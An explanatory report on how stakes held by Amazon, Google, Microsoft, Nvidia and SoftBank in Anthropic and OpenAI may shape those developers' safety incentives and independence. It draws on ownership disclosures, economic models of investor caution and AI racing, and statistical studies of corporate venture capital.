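# How strategic corporate investments in AI developers affect their safety incentives and independence

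## Who the strategic investors are and what they own

Strategic investors in AI developers are companies with other businesses of their own that buy stakes in companies training frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Most of these investors make chips or rent out computing power. The largest sums have gone to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both rent Anthropic the chips it runs on, resell Claude to their own customers for a fee, and sell AI models that compete with Claude. Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI.

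This matters for safety because AI developers have promised to test, restrict or delay models that might cause serious harm, and keeping such a promise can cost both the developer and its investors money. An investor might therefore make a developer less careful, or more careful if it fears the losses from an accident. People who argue about this often confuse a right that an investor holds with a documented use of that right, or with a measured effect on safety. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights beyond those that come with their shares, but that holding a right is no evidence that a supplier has used it to pressure Anthropic.

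### Strategic investors and venture funds

A strategic investor is an operating company that buys a stake partly for financial return and partly to help its own business. Economists have mostly studied such investors as corporate venture capital (CVC), which means minority equity investment by an established company in a younger private firm. They usually compare CVC with independent venture capital funds, which seek only financial return. The OECD, an intergovernmental economics body, says corporate investors want to see new technology early, enter new markets and form links with promising start-ups, as well as make money.

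Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed, two venture firms that backed Anthropic, differ from strategic investors. Each had a stake worth about $25 billion at the end of Anthropic's first week on the stock market, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). Funds like these have no data centres to fill or rival models to protect, so their interest is simple: they gain if the shares go up. That does not necessarily make them favour caution, since a fund can be in a great hurry.

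Amazon's interest is harder to state, because Amazon can be a shareholder, supplier, distributor and competitor at once. Supplying AI developers can be a very large business by itself. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $230 billion with Google and Amazon over the coming decade.

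Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google also sells its own Gemini models to many of the same corporate buyers, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the three cloud providers "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that it could not fully foresee or contain the conflicts of interest.

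Strategic investors can be complementary, meaning their products gain from the developer's success, or competing, meaning their products lose from it. Nvidia is mostly complementary to Anthropic, since more demand for Claude means more demand for chips. Google is both complementary and competing. A company can also supply and compete with a developer without investing in it. SpaceX builds models that compete with Claude and rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's listing documents (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it was not among the companies that bought Anthropic shares alongside the public offering.

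### Shares, notes and seats

Equity is an ownership stake that gives its holder a claim on a share of the company's profits and on whatever remains after it has paid its debts. Voting stock also lets the holder vote on directors and major transactions. All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting shares, which Anthropic calls Class N. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that these shares have the same economic interest as the ordinary Class A shares and convert into Class A shares on certain transfers. A later buyer could therefore gain voting rights that Google and Amazon did not have.

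Amazon put much of its money into Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Some of the notes became shares when Anthropic listed. The rest cannot convert while a 12% ownership cap applies, and Amazon chose not to waive it for the listing. Lichtenberg reports that converting every note would raise Amazon's stake from 14.6% to 23.6%, and the extra shares would have been worth roughly $128 billion at the offer price. Amazon therefore stands to gain or lose more than its 14.6% stake suggests.

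An investor can also hold a board seat, which lets it name a director who votes on decisions such as hiring or dismissing the chief executive. The director owes a duty to the company, not just to the investor. An observer seat lets the investor send someone who attends meetings and reads the board papers but does not vote. Information rights entitle it to regular documents such as accounts, budgets and forecasts.

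A supplier or reseller may learn a lot about a developer without any of these. Anthropic warned in its prospectus (the document it published for buyers of its shares) that the marketplace arrangements let cloud providers see its prices and commercial terms, and that they might use what they learn about its operations in their own competing work. Lawyers routinely have companies include such warnings, and Anthropic did not report that any provider had used the information this way. Still, the warning is a reason not to judge influence by voting rights alone.

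### The main holdings in December 2026

The figures below come from several dates and vary in reliability. Anthropic's are the most reliable because the company had to publish them in order to list. The 14.6% and 13.4% stakes leave out 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) has since announced that the banks bought all of them, which reduced Amazon's and Google's stakes by less than 0.2 percentage points each. The same announcement lists the seven companies that bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. The table's figures for money pledged to Anthropic before 2026 come from Fortune (2026).

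OpenAI is not publicly listed, so information about who owns it comes mainly from its investors' disclosures. Microsoft reported a stake of about 27% at the end of 2025 "on an as-converted basit", which counts everything convertible into shares as already converted (filing summarised in Game Industry Library, 2026). It reported the same percentage for March 2026. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, has paid OpenAI another $30 billion since then, so Microsoft's share is probably a little lower today. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026) gives SoftBank's own figures. The evidence for Amazon's stake in OpenAI is the weakest, as it comes from a July *Financial Times* report repeated in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

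| Investor and developer | Stake | Money paid in | Investor's other roles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, non-voting, plus unconverted notes | About $18 billion | Supplier, distributor, competitor | Lichtenberg |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4%, non-voting | About $33 billion, of which $10 billion in the placement | Supplier, distributor, competitor | Lichtenberg |
| AMD in Anthropic | About 0.2%, non-voting | $2.5 billion in the placement | Chip supplier | Zinner |
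| Broadcom in Anthropic | About 0.1%, non-voting | About $1 billion in the placement | Equipment supplier, possible lender | Zinner |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC in Anthropic | Non-voting shares from the placement, together about 1%; Nvidia and Microsoft also invested earlier | About $12.5 billion together in the placement; in late 2025 Nvidia had committed $10 billion and Microsoft $5 billion | Nvidia: chips. Microsoft: supplier, distributor, competitor. Micron and TSMC: memory and chips for the whole industry | Anthropic, Fortune |
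| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (December 2025) | $11.7 billion of $13 billion committed | Supplier, distributor, competitor | Game Industry Library |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | About 13% (October 2026) | $64.6 billion | Owner of the chip designer Arm, partner in data centres | EconoTimes |
| Amazon in OpenAI | About 5% (July 2026) | $50 billion | Supplier, distributor, competitor | Insider Monkey |

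The percentages bought in the placement are small because all seven buyers together took a little over 2% of Anthropic. For most of them, the shares are probably worth less than the business they get from Anthropic. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

Nvidia pledged $30 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, in the same funding round as Amazon. In its best-known deal with OpenAI, in October 2025, AMD gave the developer the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral in September 2025 and received about 11% of the company. Nvidia also invested in Elon Musk's xAI, but SpaceX bought xAI outright in February 2026, so xAI is now part of a larger company and no longer a developer with a minority strategic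 investor.

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call it common ownership when one investor holds stakes in two or more rivals. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (2026) interprets these stakes as hedges, because if Amazon's own models disappoint, Amazon still owns part of whoever wins. Such an investor may care less about which developer comes first than about how much computing power they all buy.

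SoftBank fits the definition of a strategic investor less well. It holds its OpenAI shares through an investment fund, Vision Fund 2, and much of its interest is in the share price. It is also unusually exposed to that price, because it issued debt to pay for its October instalment and in August borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. A delay that lowered OpenAI's valuation for six months could matter more to SoftBank than to Microsoft, which paid far less for a stake twice the size.

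### Safety commitments, governance and release decisions

An investor could influence three things at a developer. One is its safety commitments, the published promises to test, restrict or delay a model under stated conditions. A cloud provider has reason to want strict commitments, because it offers the developer's models to its own corporate customers and would share the blame for a serious failure. But it has also built data centres expecting the developer to keep growing, and a promise to pause puts that growth at risk. Google also has a competitive reason to favour strict promises at Anthropic, because withholding a Claude model would reduce competition for Gemini.

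Governance covers who chooses and removes a developer's directors and what those directors must consider. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. An investor with tens of billions of dollars at stake would ordinarily prefer directors who answer to shareholders, but Google may well prefer independent trustees to a board controlled by Amazon, and Amazon may feel the same about Google. Open control would also attract regulators. Siegler thinks avoiding their attention is the only reason the stakes stop short of control, but he is guessing at motives and offers no evidence.

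A release decision sets when a developer makes a model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. A distributor wants new models early because its fees grow with sales, but it may want a slower or narrower release if the model could help attackers break into its own systems. A competitor may welcome any delay.

These interests give Amazon reasons both for and against a quick release. Suppose that holding back a Claude model for some weeks costs Anthropic $1 billion in profit. With a 14.6% stake, Amazon bears about $146 million of that loss. It also loses its marketplace fee on the missing sales, and perhaps some future orders for computing power. But it recovers something from customers who switch to Nova, and a little from those who switch to OpenAI, where it owns about 5%. Amazon may consider the delay worth the lost money if it thinks the model has even a small chance of causing a disaster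 that would wreck the value of its shares. An outsider cannot calculate the net effect without Amazon's internal figures, and it could differ from one model to the next.

Whether Amazon could get its way depends on Anthropic's independence, meaning its practical ability to decide against an investor's interest and withstand the consequences. Anthropic can move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips according to price and performance, which gives it some protection against any one of them. But most of its computing capacity in the first nine months of 2026 came from a handful of suppliers under long-term contracts, so it could still find it hard to leave them.

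No published study seems to have directly measured the effect of strategic investment on AI safety. OECD researchers followed 240 corporate investment programmes and more than 44,000 start-ups, but they measured patents, citations and acquisitions. Their method would be hard to repeat for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and the largest independent ones share many investors, which leaves almost nothing to compare them with. Even if researchers found a difference, the investment might not have caused it, because a developer with a cautious reputation may attract a different sort of investor.

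The evidence therefore has to come from several kinds of sources. Contracts and charters can establish what rights an investor has. Court files, regulators' findings and the history of particular releases can sometimes show an investor using those rights. Measurements of the effects have to come from other industries, especially drug development, where companies also have to decide whether to stop risky projects and researchers can count how often they do.

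## What economic theory predicts about an investor's taste for caution

Economists have mostly studied strategic investors as a source of help for young companies. Their models consider whether products sell but leave out dangerous accidents. Still, the models explain when an investor's interests differ from those of the company it has funded. With a few additions, the same reasoning applies to an AI developer deciding whether to hold back a model.

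### Support, ownership and effort

*A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models an entrepreneur who can take money from an independent venture capitalist or from a corporation with a business of its own. Either investor can also help the start-up, for instance with technical advice or introductions to customers, but no contract can describe that help precisely enough for a court to enforce it. The investor therefore helps only as much as it profits from helping. A venture capitalist profits through its shares, while a corporation also gains or loses through the start-up's effect on its own business.

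Suppose support costs the investor $10 million and raises the start-up's value by $100 million. An investor with 15% of the shares gains $15 million, so it helps. If the start-up's success also adds $20 million to the investor's own profits, the investor would help even if it owned no shares. If the success instead reduces those profits by $20 million, the investor gains from helping only if it owns more than 30% of the shares.

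Hellmann concluded that an entrepreneur should take a corporation's money when the two businesses are complementary. If the start-up competes mildly with the corporation, the entrepreneur prefers an independent venture capitalist. If it competes strongly, both should invest, with the venture capitalist leading and the corporation passive. Contracts seem to follow this pattern. Masulis and Nahata (2013), in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, examined 273 pairings of a corporate investor with a start-up that later went public. They found that investors that competed with the start-up got a smaller share of board seats than complementary ones, after allowing for the size of their investments.

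An investor can support a developer without encouraging caution, though. A cloud provider that gives a developer everything it asks for may help the developer build dangerous models sooner. One that withholds computing power might slow the developer down, or might leave its safety researchers without the chips they need.

*Strategic versus Financial Investors* (Arping and Falconieri, 2009) bears more directly on caution, because the investor in its model can stop a project. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of success and would then pay the investor $100 million, while closing it now would recover $40 million. A purely financial investor compares an expected $30 million with a certain $40 million and closes it. A strategic investor that would gain another $50 million in its own business if the project succeeded expects $45 million and continues. Arping and Falconieri were concerned that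 entrepreneurs make less effort once they know the investor won't close the project. That problem doesn't arise if the side benefit is small, because the threat of closure remains believable. But a large side benefit could also make an investor reluctant to stop a project on safety grounds.

In *The Management of Innovation*, Aghion and Tirole (1994) considered who should own an innovation when a research unit develops it, a customer pays for the research, and no contract can specify how hard anyone works. More effort by the research unit or more investment by the customer raises the chance of success. If the customer owns the innovation, the research unit gains nothing from success and makes no effort, while the customer invests the right amount. If the research unit owns it, the two sides bargain over a licence once the innovation exists. With equal bargaining power, each gets half the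 value, so if the innovation is worth $100 million, each side works or invests as though it were worth $50 million.

Neither arrangement is perfect, and the better one depends on whose contribution matters more. According to the summary in *Conflict and Cooperation on R&D Markets* (Billette de Villemeur and Versaevel, 2003), the research unit should be independent if extra effort from it is sufficiently more valuable than extra investment from the customer. But a research unit short of cash cannot compensate the customer for giving up ownership, as Aghion's lecture slides *Incitations à innover* (2016) explain, so the customer may end up as the owner even when the research unit would make better use of ownership. Kusterer and Schmitz tested the theory in a laboratory with 576 participants in *The management of innovation* (2017). Ownership affected both how much participants invested and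 how they divided the revenue, as Aghion and Tirole had predicted.

Safety work is much like the effort in Aghion and Tirole's model. A contract can specify how much computing power a developer buys and when its models must reach a marketplace, but it is much harder to specify how thoroughly the developer should search for dangerous behaviour, or to prove later that it didn't search hard enough. A developer that owns its models therefore has more reason to be careful with them than one that works for hire, and giving half of the gains to an investor weakens that reason. The analogy is limited, because effort in the model makes a valuable innovation more likely, and a developer that keeps more of the gains also has more reason to hurry.

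Aghion's slides also cover a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. They showed that people paid for performance concentrate on the tasks that others can measure well and neglect the rest. Revenue and release dates are easy to measure, so an investor that rewards a developer for them could draw effort away from safety without intending to.

### An illustration: one month's delay

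The following example is an illustration with invented figures. A developer has finished a model and could hold it back for a month of further testing. The delay would cost the developer V in lost profit and would cut the chance of a serious accident by p. The accident would cost the developer D. It therefore gains from delaying if

pD > V,

or in other words if p is greater than V/D. With V = $100 million and D = $10 billion, the threshold is 1%. If a month of testing cuts the chance of an accident by more than one percentage point, the developer should wait.

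An investor with a share s of the developer bears that share of both the lost profit and the accident. It also earns a side profit M for each month the model is on sale, perhaps from marketplace fees and extra demand for its chips. In an accident it would itself lose E, for example because the model harmed its own cloud customers or because regulators restricted its own AI products. It prefers delay if

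p(sD + E) > sV + M.

To see which of the two is more cautious, take the point at which the developer is exactly indifferent, where p = V/D. The investor's share of the avoided accident is then worth sV, which is also its share of the lost profit. These cancel, so the investor prefers delay at that point only if E × V/D is greater than M. Rearranged, the investor is the more cautious party only if

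E/M > D/V.

The investor is therefore more cautious than the developer only if its other business's loss from an accident, divided by what that business earns from a month of sales (M), is greater than the developer's loss divided by its monthly profit (D/V). In the example, D/V is 100, so if M is $60 million, the investor's other business would have to lose more than $6 billion in an accident.

| Who decides | Cost of the month's delay | Loss in an accident | Prefers delay if p is above |
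|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Investor with s = 15%, M = $60 million, E = $2 billion | $75 million | $3.5 billion | 2.1% |
| The same investor with E = $10 billion | $75 million | $11.5 billion | 0.65% |

The size of the shareholding affects how far apart the two parties are on caution, but not which of them is more cautious. With E at $2 billion, an investor with no shares would want to wait only if p were above 3%, one with 15% would wait above 2.1%, and one with 50% would wait above 1.6%. A bigger stake makes an impatient supplier somewhat less impatient because more of its money is tied up in the developer.

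M includes only the income that a delay would take away, which is harder to estimate than it looks. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion in a single quarter, but a month's delay may not cost Microsoft billions, because a developer with a long-term compute commitment has to pay for the capacity whether or not it releases a model that month. The lost income may be mostly marketplace fees and some later orders. M would be much larger if the delay put the developer's ability to pay its bills in doubt.

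M can also be negative. Suppose the investor sells a competing model and would earn an extra $80 million from customers who switch to it during the delay. Its net side profit from the release is then $60 million minus $80 million, or minus $20 million. Delay would therefore gain it $20 million, more than the $15 million it would lose on its shares, so it would want the delay even if the testing did nothing for safety. Outsiders could easily mistake this for caution, but the investor would be just as keen to delay a harmless model as a dangerous one.

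### Stakes in rival developers

Common ownership changes the calculation in a similar way. Suppose the investor with E = $2 billion also owns 20% of a rival developer, and the rival gains $80 million from the delay. The investor gets back $16 million of the $75 million that the delay costs it. Its threshold falls from 2.1% to 1.7%, still well above the developer's 1%. The rival would have to gain $200 million for the two thresholds to be equal.

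The investor's stake in the rival could matter more because of how an accident would affect the rival. If a disaster at one developer led governments to restrict the whole industry, the rival would lose value too. A $5 billion loss at the rival would cost the investor another $1 billion and lower the investor's threshold to about 1.3%. If customers instead switched to the rival, the investor would recover some of its losses there, and the stake would raise the threshold.

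The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, includes this kind of shared interest. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is what the paper calls enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

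When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each team sets its safety at μ/(en), where μ is the highest possible level of skill, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. At this level, two effects of cutting safety slightly balance. The cut improves the team's chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is higher, but it also raises the risk of disaster if the team was going to win anyway. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With five teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 leads to safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster falls to 60% at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.2.

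Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. They did not discuss shareholders, but an investor in two rivals has lower enmity almost by definition. If it owns 20% of one developer and 10% of another, and the prize is worth the same to both developers, a win by the second is worth half as much to the investor as a win by the first, so its enmity is 0.5. With equal stakes, its enmity would be zero.

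More recent models suggest this could matter a great deal. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs as AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months. If they had to follow a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, it would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%. The 18 months and 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real danger.

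Gan attributes the excess speed to two causes. Labs want to beat one another to a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk that its own speed creates. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. Neither cause would apply to an investor with equal stakes in all three labs, because it wouldn't care who won and would bear part of the damage wherever the accident happened. It would want something close to Gan's common rule. An investor that persuaded only one lab to slow down would achieve much less, because the rivals slow only part of the way in response.

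Rivals may be cautious even without a common owner if the danger is great enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can keep changing their speed. A disaster would end the profits of both. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, they hold back out of self-interest when their capabilities get too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

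These two models differ on how information affects safety, which matters for an investor that has inside information about more than one developer. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other. The second assumption seems more realistic for AI developers, since they release AI models repeatedly and watch each other closely.

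The first of two serious objections to relying on common owners for safety is that they may weaken competition in ways that harm customers. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic has some reason to prefer fewer accidents, but also some reason to prefer higher prices. *Common Ownership, Market Power, and Innovation*, a working paper by the economist Xavier Vives, quotes the European Commission's 2017 decision on the merger of Dow and DuPont, in which the Commission treated common shareholding among agrochemical companies as a sign that innovation competition "should be less intense". Less competition isn't always worse, because firms that expect rivals to copy their discoveries may invest too little in research. López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, found that overlapping ownership can benefit society, but only if firms learn enough from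 each other's research. When they learn a moderate amount, it raises spending on research but reduces output.

The other objection is that common owners may lack the power to act on their preferences. In the race model, the team that feels the enmity also chooses the precautions. At a real developer, executives and staff make that choice, and they usually hold shares in their own company and none in the rival. Amazon has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Anthropic shares carry no votes. Hellmann's reasoning also implies that an entrepreneur has the most reason to keep an investor passive when the investor's products compete with the start-up's. So the investor that would gain most from slowing a developer down may well have the least power to do it.

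### What the models leave out

The thresholds in the illustration count only losses to the developer and the investor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If the accident also caused outsiders $50 billion in unrecoverable losses, total losses would be $62 billion with E at $2 billion, while delay would cost the developer and investor $160 million together. If customers lose little by waiting, the delay is then worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.26%, compared with thresholds of 1% for the developer and 0.65% for the investor with most to lose. An investor can therefore make a developer more careful but still leave it much less careful than the public would want.

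The racing models also leave out harm to people outside the firms. Gan's common rule omits losses beyond the labs' own stakes, and Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as an end to the firms' profits. Limited liability widens the gap. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the developer, making it ten times worse adds nothing to D.

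The illustration also assumes that the developer and the investor both know p. The developer's own researchers may be unsure of it, and the investor usually depends on what they choose to share. If another month of testing would cut the risk by 2%, the investor with E = $10 billion should insist on waiting, but if it believes the figure is 0.5%, it will prefer the release. A developer in a hurry has some reason to encourage that belief. An investor that recognizes it is poorly informed might demand more testing, or it might leave the decision to the experts.

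Finally, an investor who prefers delay may not get it. The outcome depends on bargaining power, and so partly on how badly the developer needs money. A well-funded developer can refuse a request that a struggling one would have to accept. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, found that biotechnology firms with more money kept more control rights in their alliances.

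An investor without votes can still bargain through the price of what it sells. If the month of testing would cut the risk by 1.2%, the investor with E = $2 billion would lose $33 million from the delay, while the developer would gain $20 million. The investor could offer a $25 million discount on computing power in return for an immediate release, and both companies would be better off. The investor with E = $10 billion could instead use a discount to buy a delay. If the testing would cut the risk by 0.9%, waiting would cost the developer $10 million and gain the investor more than $28 million, so a $15 million discount would be enough to persuade the developer to wait.

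## Statistical studies of priorities and risk-taking in firms with corporate investors

Companies don't publish how much another month of testing would have reduced the chance of an accident, so nobody can test the models of caution directly. Economists who study corporate venture capital have instead used public records, mainly of patents, citations from later patents, stock market listings and investment dates. These records reveal something about what a firm concentrates on and how its investors react when a project goes badly.

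### Patents and tolerance of failure

Until recently, most of the evidence suggested that corporate investors make young firms more inventive. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) examined 2,129 venture-backed firms that went public between 1980 and 2004, 462 of which had at least one corporate investor. In the years around their listing, firms with a corporate investor averaged four patents a year, while the others averaged 1.6.

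The corporate-backed firms were slightly larger and spent more on research, which explains part of that gap. After adjusting for such differences, Chemmanur and colleagues found that corporate-backed firms filed about 27% more patents in the three years before listing, and about 45% more in the listing year and the three years after it. Their patents from before the listing also received about 18% more citations from later patents, and those from after it received about 13% more.

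The corporate-backed firms had somewhat different priorities too. Three years after listing, their annual research spending equaled 23% of their assets, compared with 13% at independently backed firms of similar size in the same industry. They made less profit, although their margins were roughly the same as the other firms' by the fifth year.

Chemmanur and colleagues offered two explanations for the extra patents. One is that a corporation understands its own industry. Start-ups in the same industry as their corporate backer filed 44% more patents before listing than independently backed firms. For start-ups in other industries, the difference before listing was small enough to be due to chance, but after listing it was 31%.

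The other explanation is that corporate investors tolerate failure better. An independent fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and its managers typically keep 20% of the profits. A corporate fund has no such deadline, and most pay their managers a salary and a bonus linked to the parent company's results. Chemmanur and colleagues measured tolerance by how long each investor kept putting money into start-ups that eventually failed. Corporate investors averaged 2.62 years, two months longer than the 2.46 years for independent investors. The gap grew to about four months after adjusting for the investors' experience and specialisms. The more patient a firm's corporate backers were, compared with the investors in similar firms, the larger its lead in patents.

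A delay of two to four months is not very long, and it may not be caused by patience. Arping and Falconieri's model predicts the same delay when a strategic investor keeps a poor project going to benefit its other business. The difference matters for safety because a developer can more easily abandon a model that does badly in safety tests if its investor forgives failure, and less easily if its investor is reluctant to stop any project.

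It is also unclear whether these results apply to AI. The extra patents came mainly from drug and chemical firms and from makers of computers and electronics. Software and internet firms with corporate backers were no more inventive than those without. AI developers write software, but they depend on specialised hardware far more than the software firms of the 1990s did.

### Selection effects

Corporations may have chosen firms that were going to file more patents anyway, which economists call a selection effect. The best way to rule this out would be to assign investors to start-ups at random. That is impossible in practice, so researchers use several substitutes.

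Chemmanur and colleagues used matching to compare similar firms. They estimated how likely each firm was to have a corporate backer, based on its size, profits, research spending and other characteristics, then compared each corporate-backed firm with the three independently backed firms whose estimated likelihood was closest. The difference in the number of patents was about 25% before listing and 45% after, almost the same as without matching. Most of the difference in citations after listing disappeared.

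Chemmanur and colleagues had no accounts from before the firms went public, so they had to match firms on figures from the listing year. By then, outside investors had been involved with the corporate-backed firms for more than four years on average and could already have changed those figures. Matching also can't adjust for anything missing from the accounts, such as unusually talented founders.

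Another method is to compare changes instead of levels. For example, start-ups that attract corporate money might already file three patents a year, while others file two. If both groups file one more patent a year than before once the investment is made, the corporate-backed firms will be ahead by four to three, even though corporate money has made no difference. Comparing the changes correctly gives an effect of zero.

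Chemmanur and colleagues did this for venture-backed firms in general, including those that never went public. Firms whose first funding round came from a corporation pulled ahead of the others by about 2% after two years and 7.5% after five. Among those that later went public, the lead was about 5% in the fifth year. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which cover firms that took corporate money in any round, but they suggest that the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

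This method removes any difference between firms that stays constant over time. It doesn't account for the possibility that corporations use their knowledge of the industry to pick start-ups that are about to make a breakthrough. Chemmanur and colleagues thought the investment was the more likely cause of the extra patents, but accepted that selection might explain some of them.

Researchers can also look for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a firm gets corporate money but has no other connection with how inventive the firm is. For instance, a corporation might start investing in a city's start-ups because it happened to open an office there. If those start-ups then file more patents than similar ones elsewhere, the money is probably the cause. The method fails if the corporation chose the city because its start-ups already looked promising.

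Kim and Park (2017), in *Two Faces of Early Corporate Venture Capital Funding*, used an instrumental variable to study 473 American start-ups in information and communications technology. Start-ups that received corporate money in their first three years were expected to file 3.18 patents a year, compared with 0.42 for those that received it later and 0.53 for those with only independent investors. Kim and Park argue that early investors have a lasting influence because a new firm is still forming its habits. But the sixfold difference between start-ups with early corporate money and those with only independent investors is much larger than any Chemmanur and colleagues found, so some selection bias may well remain.

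The start-ups with early corporate money were also 63% less likely to go public, and the effect was stronger if the founders had never started a firm before. Kim and Park point out that a corporation has reasons to keep a start-up private, since a listed company must reveal more about its technology and has new shareholders to satisfy. This result bears more directly on independence than the patent counts do, because listing gives a firm another source of money. However, the start-ups may just have concentrated on research and neglected the other things a company needs before it can list.

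### What a corporate investor provides besides money

Industry studies suggest that much of the benefit of corporate investment comes from the corporation's equipment, staff and experience. Alvarez-Garrido and Dushnitsky (2016) studied 545 American biotechnology firms founded between 1990 and 2003, and found that the corporate-backed firms produced more innovations than those with only independent investors. How well they did depended on whether they could use the corporation's assets and on what the US Food and Drug Administration required of their products.

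*When does corporate venture capital add value for new ventures?* (Park and Steensma, 2012) found something similar among computer, semiconductor and wireless firms. Corporate money helped most when a start-up needed specialised assets or worked in an uncertain market. But Park and Steensma also noted that close ties to one corporation can prevent a start-up from using the assets of others.

Frontier AI developers meet both of Park and Steensma's conditions. They need very large numbers of specialised chips, and it is unclear which of their products will still be selling in five years. A cloud provider's help is therefore probably worth a lot to them, but they would find it harder to give up as its value grows.

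*Dumb money or smart money*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), concluded that start-ups captured significantly less value from these relationships than their corporate investors did.

Not every industry shows a benefit. Pahnke, Katila and Eisenhardt (2015), in *Who Takes You to the Dance?*, studied all the American start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery and interviewed people in the industry. According to Kim and Park, the study found no significant effect of corporate funding on innovation, which may partly be because modest effects are hard to detect in such a small industry.

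Pahnke and colleagues were mainly interested in institutional logics, the norms and practices that each type of funder takes for granted. If a start-up adopts these, an investor can influence it without giving it an instruction. Suppose a cloud provider always announces new products at an annual conference. A developer it funds might begin to plan its models around that date even though no contract requires it, and someone who later looked for evidence of pressure would find none.

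A "corporate-backed" firm in these studies typically has independent investors too, because most corporate investors put money in alongside independent funds, which usually lead the deal. Park and Steensma (2013), in *The Selection and Nurturing Effects of Corporate Investors on New Venture Innovativeness*, note that the two kinds of investor may have conflicting interests. A firm's behaviour could then depend on which of them has more influence, and patent counts don't measure that.

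### The OECD's contrary result

The largest and most recent study, *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* (Berger, Calligaris and colleagues, 2026), was written for the OECD. It covered 240 investment programmes, which belonged to 116 large North American and European corporations and made up about 80% of all corporate venture capital activity. After first receiving corporate investment, start-ups filed fewer patents than comparable start-ups with other venture investors. The decline was greatest when the corporation came from a highly digital sector, as most strategic investors in AI developers do.

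The start-ups' patents nevertheless received more citations than those of comparable firms, including patents filed before the corporation invested. An investment cannot improve an existing invention, so it probably made the start-ups better known. Some of the citations may have come from the investors themselves. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2020) found that corporations became more likely to cite a start-up's patents only after investing in it. Citations are therefore a poor guide to whether corporate money improves research.

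Selection might also explain part of the decline. Berger and colleagues found that corporations favour start-ups with many patents. If they tend to invest just after an unusually productive period, the number of new patents will fall back towards normal whatever the investor does. Comparing these start-ups with others that have similar records reduces this problem but can't fully distinguish a lucky year from lasting ability.

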